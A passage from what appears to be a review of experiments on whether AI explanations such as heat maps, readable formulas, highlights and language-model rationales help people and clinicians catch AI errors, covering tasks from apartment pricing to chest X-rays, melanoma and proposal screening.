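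| What participants saw | Average error in years | How reasonable the maps seemed, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | |
| Photograph and prediction | 8.4 | |
| Prediction and the model's own map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Prediction and the other model's map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Prediction and random patches | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The AI alone had an average error of 8.5 years. People were clearly more accurate when they saw its prediction, but adding a map, whether good or bad, made no significant difference. Another group saw no map but read that the AI was a teammate called Pat who "isn't perfect". Their average error was 8.0 years, the same as for people who saw the model's own maps.

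Faulty maps also did not significantly push people's guesses away from the AI's predictions. The margin of error allows for a moderate effect, with random patches moving guesses up to about a year and a half further away. Some participants noticed that the highlights were in the wrong place, for example on a wall, but several followed the predictions anyway because the ages sounded right.

That was a sensible choice in this experiment, because the predictions came from the better model whatever the map showed. A model that really relied on the background would probably make strange predictions as well as strange maps, and people might react differently to both together. But the result is some evidence against the idea that any technical-looking picture persuades people. If that were true, random patches should have drawn people's guesses towards the AI's predictions, and there was no sign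 that they did.

The model's own maps may not have been very informative either. Chu and colleagues made them with integrated gradients and ignored whether values were positive or negative. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps of this kind can still look much the same after the model's weights are randomized. The maps do depend on the model to some extent, however, since the model trained on misleading backgrounds produced visibly different ones.

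Heat maps and similar explanations have had clearer effects, both good and bad, in other tasks. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), 1,200 people labelled biological species in images. AI assistance made them more accurate, but those who saw explanations copied the AI's predictions more often, even when the predictions were wrong. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), people worked on a video task with an AI that recognised activities. They were faster and made fewer errors with accurate explanations than with the AI's answers alone, but they did worse with inaccurate explanations than with none.

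The difference may depend on how much work the explanation saves. Chu and colleagues' participants needed only five or six seconds for each face, so a heat map could hardly save them time. Watching video takes longer, so an explanation that points to the right place may save more effort. This would fit the cost-benefit account of Vasconcelos and colleagues. Labelling species is a different problem, because a person who doesn't know the species may be unable to tell whether the highlighted feature is the right one.

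### A model people can read, and a mistake they miss

Rudin's remedy for misleading explanations is a model that people can read directly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such models help people notice mistakes. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a simple formula that added a fixed amount for each feature, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot.

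Some participants saw these amounts, while others saw only the formula's price. The formula used either two features or eight. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments, and the two formulas gave the same rounded price for nearly all of them, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

The formula did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than an apartment of the same size with one bathroom. An attentive person could have noticed the strange layout and, if the formula was visible, the reason for the inflated price.

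In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting its prices, so they evidently understood it. Yet people who could see how the formula worked stayed closer to its inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who could not. On ordinary apartments, people followed the visible two-feature formula no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, although they would have done better by copying the two-feature formula's prices. A second experiment, with prices closer to the American average, gave much the same results.

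Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. Two further experiments supported this:

- In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the formula. Showing how it worked then made no significant difference to whether they corrected its mistakes.
- In the fourth, with 800 people, some participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the price. With it, the difference was no longer significant.

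The formula in the fourth experiment used only two features, so a long list of numbers was not needed to cause the problem.

The visible amounts were a completely faithful explanation, because they were the model. Participants who saw them still accepted more of the model's error than people who had no explanation. So, as Fok and Weld would expect, faithfulness alone does not make an overseer better at catching mistakes.

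The experiments provide much less evidence about whether Rudin is right to prefer readable models. They compared a visible formula with a hidden one, not with a black box and a post hoc explanation, which is the practice Rudin objects to. The participants were also lay people who had practised on ten apartments at most, whereas a judge or loan officer could learn a model's weaknesses over months.

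Rudin also values readable models because developers and auditors can find their faults before anyone relies on them. The experiments offer some support for this. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see from the formula's amounts that it overvalued bathrooms, so they were able to invent apartments that it would misprice. They note that this weakness would have been harder to find in a black box. A readable model may therefore be more useful for examining the model itself than for judging its outputs one at a time.

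### Highlights help when people already know the answer

People's own ability to do the task might explain why highlights helped with book reviews but not with beer reviews. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) tested a closely related idea with 200 people. Participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options. An AI suggested an answer, and about half the participants also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against that answer.

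Zhang and colleagues measured how hard each biography was by asking participants to classify some of them without AI. If *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, then

difficulty = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8.

The 0.2 is there because the most popular of five answers must get at least 20% of the choices. Scores run from 0, when everyone chooses the same answer, to 1, when the answers are evenly spread. The analysis used 14 biographies that the AI had classified wrongly. Their scores ranged from 0.1, where 92% of people chose the same answer, to 0.66, where about 47% did.

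On easy biographies, people who saw highlights accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who did not. This advantage shrank as the biographies became harder, and on the hardest ones people with highlights accepted more wrong suggestions. The odds ratios in the paper imply that the two groups were equally likely to accept a wrong suggestion at a difficulty of about 0.5, where 60% of people working alone would agree on an answer.

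Zhang and colleagues think that people with a clear answer of their own can use it to check the AI's. Someone who is sure that a biography describes a surgeon will see that the highlighted words are a poor reason to call the person a teacher. But someone unsure whether it describes a physician or a surgeon has no clear answer to check against, and a highlighted word may be enough to decide their choice.

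This is compatible with the maze experiments, in which explanations helped most with the hardest mazes, because the two tasks are hard in different ways. A large maze takes a lot of effort to solve, but it has one clear solution that a person can check. A hard biography leaves several plausible answers, though it takes no more effort to read than an easy one. An explanation can therefore save effort on a maze even if it can't remove the doubt about a biography.

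The evidence for this pattern is only suggestive. The change with difficulty was statistically significant for how often people accepted wrong suggestions (*p* = 0.039), but not for how often they chose the correct profession (*p* = 0.118). Even on easy biographies, people with highlights accepted more wrong answers than they would have chosen without any AI. Zhang and colleagues analysed only biographies on which the AI was wrong, so it is unclear whether people with highlights became better at spotting errors on the easy ones or more sceptical of all the AI's suggestions, including the correct ones.

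If the pattern holds, these explanations suit large numbers of simple decisions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of checking clear-cut cases in content moderation, where staff decide whether online posts break the rules. The explanations would be less suited to hard diagnoses and predictions of reoffending, even though people often ask for them there.

### Why preferences and practice questions mislead

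Researchers can avoid experiments on real decisions by asking people which explanations they like or trust, or by setting a proxy task, in which people predict what the AI will decide instead of making the decision themselves. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, found that both methods can mislead researchers about how an explanation will work in use.

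The participants saw photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients in each meal, and it was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four photographs of meals the AI considered similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. In the real task, another 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendations with both kinds of explanation.

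| | Similar photographs | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Real task: people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The people making real decisions preferred explanations that listed ingredients and trusted them more, but they caught far more of the AI's mistakes when the explanations showed photographs. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and a person could see the mistake by comparing the meal with four pictures of fries.

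People in the proxy task preferred the photographs, but for reasons that did not carry over to real decisions. They predicted the AI's answers equally well with either explanation, so their scores did not show that one would be much better for catching errors. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that proxy tasks mislead because people must study the explanation to answer. In a real decision, they can glance at it or ignore it. When 11 further participants had to think aloud while making real decisions, 8 preferred the photographs, as people in the proxy task had.

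Other experiments show the same gap between ratings and results. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw hand-picked adaptive highlights called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group was no more accurate. Chu and colleagues' participants rated random patches 4.71 out of 7 on average for being understandable and reasonable.

Buçinca and colleagues found that explanations raised overall accuracy to 74%, from 68% with recommendations alone. The comparison group had only 19 people, and the statistical test appears to have counted each answer as independent evidence, which would exaggerate the certainty of the result. A repeat of the experiment produced the same main findings, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the AI was so much better than people working alone that agreeing with it more often could have produced the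 gain.

### What the experiments show when pooled

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. To put different tasks on one scale, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, an effect of 0.2 on this scale is small and 0.5 is medium.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found that adding explanations to an AI's predictions had no effect on users' performance. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) cites a figure of 0.07 from that analysis. If that is the true difference, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outperform a randomly chosen person without them about 52% of the time.

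An experiment would need about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. The experiments on reviews, ages and apartment prices had about 80 to 250 people in most groups, so a non-significant result from any one of them cannot rule out such an effect. An average near zero can also hide opposite effects when the recommendation is right and when it is wrong, as happened with the overall scores on the beer reviews.

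*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size (Hedges' g) of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). Whether the AI provided an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

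This last finding is less direct than Schemmer and colleagues' comparison because it mostly comes from comparing experiments that used explanations with others that did not, and the two groups may also have differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. The results varied greatly between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that explanations may work differently with different kinds of AI, but they had too few studies to test this.

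People's own skill mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the two together beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people alone identified 81% of birds correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Zhang and colleagues' results with easy and hard biographies are consistent with this.

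Two meta-analyses from 2026 add evidence. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled data from 4,589 participants and compared decisions made with explained AI support to unaided decisions. This comparison counts any benefit from the AI's recommendation itself as a benefit of the explanation.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, extracting 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. This time, the gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002).

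The new result is a reason to test explanations from generative AI separately, but it does not show that the explanations caused the gains. The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory, and they examined many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons. The experiments with explanations may also have used better AI systems or tasks where AI help was more valuable. The gains were measured against people working without AI, so they do not show whether explanations helped anyone notice when the AI was wrong.

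## Do radiologists and other doctors catch errors that come with an explanation?

Doctors have specialist knowledge they can check an AI's advice against, unlike most participants in the experiments on reviews, ages and apartment prices. A radiologist can look at an X-ray and see that a suggested finding isn't there, and an explanation that points to the right place might make this quicker. But wrong advice can mislead doctors even without an explanation, so it helps to know first how large that effect is.

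### Wrong advice without an explanation

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Every mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

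| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. Each gap reflects both the benefit of right suggestions and the harm of wrong ones, so the table doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions.

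Wrong advice can also change where doctors look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes another mammography study, in which the AI sometimes failed to flag a cancer. When it missed one, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that they gave these cases less visual attention.

False alarms mostly affected inexperienced readers in a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers searched brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in artery walls. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or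 without the AI. The mark both gave the AI's advice and showed where it applied, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. That would require showing doctors the same wrong advice with and without an explanation.

### Biased advice with a picture that should have exposed it

Researchers made this comparison with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states between April 2022 and January 2023. Each case described a patient with acute respiratory failure and included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

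Each clinician saw two cases without AI and six with it. Three of the six had predictions from a standard model, and the other three had predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the predictions and 226 to also see explanations on the X-ray. The biased model's explanations highlighted features irrelevant to the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician had a reason to distrust the model.

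| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% (68.3% to 77.8%) | |
| Standard AI | about 76% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard AI with explanations | about 77% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased AI | about 62% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased AI with explanations | about 64% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The explanations recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost because of the biased AI, and the difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). The true effect could be anything from slight further harm to recovery of more than half the loss, but a full recovery is very unlikely. Regulators had recommended explanations as a protection against errors by AI models, and this result gives little support to that recommendation.

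This result also doesn't fit the strongest version of the opposing view. If explanations mainly persuaded clinicians to accept whatever the AI predicted, they should have lowered accuracy with the biased AI even further. Accuracy was slightly higher with explanations, if it changed at all. Fok and Weld's point that spotting a bad reason doesn't tell you the right answer may fit better.

### Boxes on the X-ray or a picture to compare it with

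The kind of explanation may matter more than whether there is one. In a 2022 experiment, 220 American physicians, 132 in radiology and 88 in internal or emergency medicine, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system called ChestAId. They opened each X-ray before seeing the advice, which they could then accept, edit or reject. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two.

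Some physicians saw boxes around the parts of the X-ray that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw a second X-ray showing a typical example of the suggested disease, with a note that the AI had found the two images similar.

| Physicians who made the right diagnosis | Boxes | Comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| AI's advice right | 92.8% of 583 readings | 85.3% of 723 readings |
| AI's advice wrong | 23.6% of 191 readings | 26.1% of 238 readings |

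Boxes were clearly better than comparison images when the advice was right. One of the largest gains was for a rib fracture, which 64% of physicians diagnosed correctly with a box and 46% with a comparison image. When the advice was wrong, physicians reached the right diagnosis only about a quarter of the time with either kind of explanation, and the 2.5-point difference was not significant. A rough calculation that treats every reading as independent puts the effect of boxes between 11 points worse and 6 points better, so a sizeable harm remains possible.

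Every physician saw one of the two kinds of explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether boxes were better than advice alone, or whether comparison images were worse. Radiologists also made the explanations by hand, drawing tighter boxes when the simulated AI was more confident. No model produced the advice, so the explanations could be convincing but could not be faithful. A heat map from a real model would often be messier, which might make it less helpful when the advice was right and less convincing when it was wrong.

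The researchers also devised a measure called simple trust, which combines how far a physician's final diagnosis agreed with the advice and how quickly the physician reached it. Someone who fully agrees after 10 seconds scores higher than someone who fully agrees after 20, and quick disagreement gives a large negative score. Boxes led to higher scores than comparison images did, whether the advice was right or wrong.

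The researchers interpret simple trust as reliance without verification, but a fast response alone doesn't show that physicians failed to check the advice. They can check it quickly when a box shows them where to look, whereas a comparison image makes them study a second X-ray. Under Vasconcelos and colleagues' cost-benefit account, a useful explanation should produce quick agreement. That doesn't justify quick agreement with wrong advice, because a physician who agrees with it has either not checked it or checked it badly.

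Physicians seem to have been unaware of the difference, since their confidence in their diagnoses and their ratings of the AI's usefulness did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation. When the AI's advice was correct, boxes helped non-radiologists only if the AI reported high confidence, and helped radiologists only if it reported low confidence. The researchers suggest that boxes shown with high confidence especially impressed the non-radiologists, while comparison images shown with low confidence made the radiologists especially sceptical.

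### Good explanations for wrong advice, and poor ones for right advice

Kayser and colleagues tested explanations from a real model on 85 people trained to read chest X-rays, though the study did not target specialist radiologists. Each participant read 80 X-rays with advice from an AI. The advice came alone for 20 of them, with a heat map for 20, with a written explanation for 20 and with both for 20. It was correct for about 70% of the X-rays.

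The researchers then sorted the cases into four named groups, based on whether the advice was right and whether radiologists had rated the explanation in the upper or lower half for factual correctness.

| | Poor explanation | Good explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice wrong | Revealing | Misleading |
| Advice right | Confusing | Convincing |

The wrong suggestion of alveolar haemorrhage described in the opening section was a misleading case. In a revealing case, the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis (the collapse of part of a lung), and the poor explanations helped readers notice the mistake. In a confusing case, the AI correctly suggested aspiration (inhaled food or fluid), but readers did worse with the poor explanations than with none.

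Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. The averages hid several differences.

Written explanations alone made readers more likely to accept the AI's finding (67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions). When the advice was wrong, readers were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. In misleading cases, they were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI when they saw text than when they saw no explanation. This readiness to agree helped in confusing cases, where they were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heat maps.

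Heat maps made readers more sensitive to the quality of the explanation. In misleading and confusing cases combined, a heat map lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. Text and a heat map together lowered it by 3.9 points, just short of statistical significance.

Combining text with a heat map worked best in revealing and convincing cases, where the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice. Estimated accuracy in these cases was about 84% with both, 79% with only a heat map, 77% with no explanation and 76.5% with only text. Kayser and colleagues think that readers used the two together to judge whether the AI was right. Text names a finding and often its location, so a reader can check whether the heat map is bright in the same place, and a mismatch would be a warning that neither explanation gives alone.

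How much the combination would help in a hospital depends on how often good explanations accompany right advice. In the researchers' material they did more often than not, because explanations of wrong advice generally contained much less correct information. But the researchers chose their 80 cases to include a wide range of explanation quality, so the mix does not reflect ordinary practice. The comparisons above are also not corrected for the number the researchers ran, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

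A doctor at work cannot tell a misleading case from a convincing one, since both have good explanations. Checking the explanation against the X-ray is therefore of limited use. A doctor who finds it accurate should be somewhat more confident in the advice, but will then be wrong when the AI has made a mistake that sounds sensible.

Readers' preferences did not reflect the danger. On average, they ranked text explanations highest, closely followed by text combined with a heat map. They ranked heat maps alone last, below no explanation. Readings also took longer with explanations, averaging 36.0 seconds without one, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both.

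### How much a heat map adds to the prediction

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated AI explanations. In one of the better studies, Jin and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. The neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. The improvement from adding the map was not statistically significant. When neurosurgeons changed a decision after seeing the map, the new decision was wrong 31% of the time.

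More than five of the six points gained therefore came from the prediction, yet Ud Din and colleagues list this study among those that showed a positive effect on diagnosis.

Their totals suggest that researchers mostly ask the questions on which explanations do well.

| What researchers measured | Studies that measured it explicitly | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Whether clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 |
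| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 |
| Safety, such as resistance to wrong advice | 6 | 2 |

The reviewers rated only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. They automatically marked down any study with fewer than 10 clinicians, and the median study had 10. None of the studies followed clinicians over time to see whether they learned when to trust a system, and almost none reported outcomes for patients.

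Several of the stronger studies found no benefit from heat maps, or some harm. In one with 28 clinicians and breast cancer images, more detailed explanations lowered accuracy compared with the simplest version of the AI's advice. In an emergency department, 45 physicians saw an AI's predictions with Grad-CAM heat maps while assessing real patients for COVID-19 pneumonia. Ud Din and colleagues report that the physicians did not change their diagnoses, even though the model was highly accurate.

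The most direct test of error detection mentioned in a review of 51 studies is not one of the 51, because people had designed the explanations by hand. Across 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, heat maps did not reduce overreliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical information. In an eye-tracking study the review also cites, physicians paid no more attention to saliency explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. Both results count against the hope that a strange-looking map will alert a doctor to a mistake.

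The reviewers are more hopeful about explanations that show examples, such as similar past cases. They argue that clinicians have to think when they compare cases but may just look at a heat map. One study with 16 readers found that similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. But the study that the reviewers consider most rigorous tested 118 non-experts, and its main results were about trust, understanding and satisfaction. In the ChestAId experiment, comparison images did worse than boxes when the advice was right and were not clearly better when it was wrong. Examples deserve more testing, but it hasn't been proven that they are better than other explanations for catching errors.

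Averages may also hide large differences between doctors. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten sonographers estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. The AI's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days, but the effect of adding explanations varied between sonographers.

### Annotations that helped doctors accept right advice

The most favourable results come from doctors who would otherwise have rejected good advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment that Susanne Gaube and colleagues published in 2023. They gave 223 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Some suggestions came with a mark on the X-ray showing the area that had determined the prediction. Some were labelled as coming from an AI and others as coming from a human radiologist.

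Physicians were more accurate with marked X-rays, and the 117 who were not radiologists benefited most. AuntMinnieEurope also reports that these non-radiologists did 5.66% better when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a person. The 106 radiologists did 3.41% better, which was not significant. Both figures measure the effect of the label, not the effect of marking the X-rays.

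Every suggestion in the experiment was correct, so an explanation that only made physicians more compliant would have looked as good as one that helped them judge the advice. The result shows that annotations can reduce underreliance among non-specialists, which is useful where no radiologist is available, but not whether annotations help physicians catch errors.

A later trial included wrong advice. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 doctors and medical trainees from 10 countries to look for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. Each read the same 50 cases in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction and once with a prediction and annotations on the scan. Annotations reduced underreliance and made readers more accurate and more confident, especially on difficult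 cases with actual bleeding.

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports some figures from the trial, which *The Lancet Digital Health* published in 2026. Fifty of the readers were radiologists, and the AI's advice was right in 80% of cases. When readers had correct, annotated advice, their odds of a right diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). A reader who would be right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time with such advice. Because the comparison is with no AI, it doesn't separate the effect of the annotations from that of the prediction. It also leaves out the cases in which the advice was wrong.

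Gaube and colleagues concluded that underreliance did more damage than overreliance. This is partly because of how often the AI was right. If 80 of 100 scans come with right advice and readers reject 15% of it, they make 12 mistakes. If they accept 50% of the wrong advice on the other 20 scans, they make 10. Underreliance then does more damage in total, even though readers are far more likely to make a mistake on a given scan when the advice is wrong.

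Annotations that make doctors more likely to agree with the AI may be worth having if a hospital wants the fewest mistakes overall. But they are a poor safeguard if the doctor's job is specifically to catch the AI's errors.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that dermatologists trusted an AI system more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when its output came with explanations. An eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), also reports a gain in accuracy.

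### Step-by-step diagnoses for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Every case included a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone. The others saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no justification, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each, or a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation.

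Radiologists who received step-by-step explanations were the most accurate. They beat the group without AI by 12.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and the group that received only a diagnosis from the AI by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

Their figures for how often radiologists followed the advice give only partial support to that conclusion.

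| Form of advice | AI's diagnosis right | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% of cases | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list (first answer) | 65% of cases | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% of cases | 91% to 94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists were far less likely to follow a wrong answer with step-by-step explanations than with the ranked list, but no less likely than with the plain diagnosis. The gain over the plain diagnosis came from a slightly better AI and from radiologists following right answers more often.

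Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove the effect of the AI's accuracy in two ways. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after they adjusted for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct. The advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which all three forms of advice were right or all three were wrong, though this left fewer cases. The AI was wrong on only four cases in the step-by-step group and five in the plain group, so the figures for wrong advice depend heavily on a few diagnoses.

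The researchers call the step-by-step format "chain of thought", but their printed example gives the diagnosis first and then the reasons for it. That makes it closer to a justification than a record of how the model reached its answer. The radiologists could check the explanation's claims against the case, which may be all they needed.

### The same explanations for patients and family doctors

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested four forms of advice on two groups with very different levels of knowledge. One form gave a prediction with only a confidence figure. The other three paired the prediction with a Grad-CAM heat map, a set of similar images or a written explanation from a language model.

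In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. The table shows how the participants' accuracy changed after they saw the AI's advice.

| Form of advice | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
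| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The forms of advice that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Written explanations did significantly more harm than the bare prediction when the AI erred (*p* = 0.035), but they were better overall because the AI was usually right. Based on these figures, a written explanation would be better than a bare prediction only if the AI were right more than about 58% of the time.

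In one case, the AI mistook an unusual mole for melanoma. In its written explanation, it noted that one half of the mole did not match the other. This asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but harmless moles can have it too. Xu and colleagues found few invented features in the explanations. More often, the AI applied real medical criteria to features that were unclear or only partly present. A person without training could see some asymmetry in the photograph and feel that they had checked the answer.

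The second experiment gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task. They looked at photographs covering more than 30 conditions and suggested up to three possible diseases for each. Their first suggestion was right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% of the time with it. The AI's wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy, whatever form the advice took, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors' expertise made them resilient. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu said that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner".

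The part about experts is hard to judge from these figures, because doctors who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. A doctor who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, but their score stays the same. To show that doctors resist bad advice, the experiment would have to report how often they adopted the AI's wrong answer, or use cases they could usually diagnose alone, as the mammography experiment did.

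Xu and colleagues also gave the same task to 320 medical students and counted how many participants in each group were "deferential", meaning that they gave right answers only when the AI was right. Deference was more common among the students. But the low starting accuracy affects this measure too. A doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have roughly a 74% chance of answering incorrectly in all two or three cases where the AI's advice was wrong, and could then count as deferential.

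The doctors also left much of the AI's correct advice unused. The AI was right about four times in five, but the doctors' first suggestion was right only a third of the time. At least one of their three suggestions was right about 60% of the time, so many of them probably listed the AI's diagnosis second or third. Written explanations raised the accuracy of these doctors' first suggestions by 17.7 percentage points, and the AI's prediction alone raised it by 25.8 points, but this difference could be due to chance.

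The study also varied whether participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice or saw the advice from the start. Among the doctors who saw written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. Even if medical knowledge protects doctors from a persuasive explanation, it may protect them less when they read the explanation before forming their own view.

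## Do written explanations from language models help readers catch errors?

In the experiment on photographs of moles, written explanations helped untrained people most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. Language models can now write such explanations for almost any judgment, from screening funding proposals to answering exam questions. Most experiments outside medicine have found that these explanations make people agree with the AI more often but do little to help them notice its mistakes. Law-school logic questions are an exception, possibly because readers can check the explanation against the passage.

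### Rationales for rejecting a proposal

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs competitions that fund social enterprises. Screeners first decide which applications go on to outside judges. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues describe a field experiment at this stage. They asked 72 experts and 156 community screeners to judge 48 real proposals for making health care more equal. The experts were MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates, and most of the community screeners were business undergraduates.

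Each proposal had to meet five criteria. Three were factual: whether the product had reached the prototype stage, addressed the competition's question and used technology. Two were matters of judgment: whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to be worth an outside judge's time. OpenAI's GPT-4 recommended advancing 20 proposals and rejecting 28. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with GPT-4's recommendations alone, or with the recommendations and a written rationale for each criterion.

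The table shows how often screeners' decisions matched the AI's.

| AI's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on factual criteria | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on matters of judgment | 24% | 44% | 56% |

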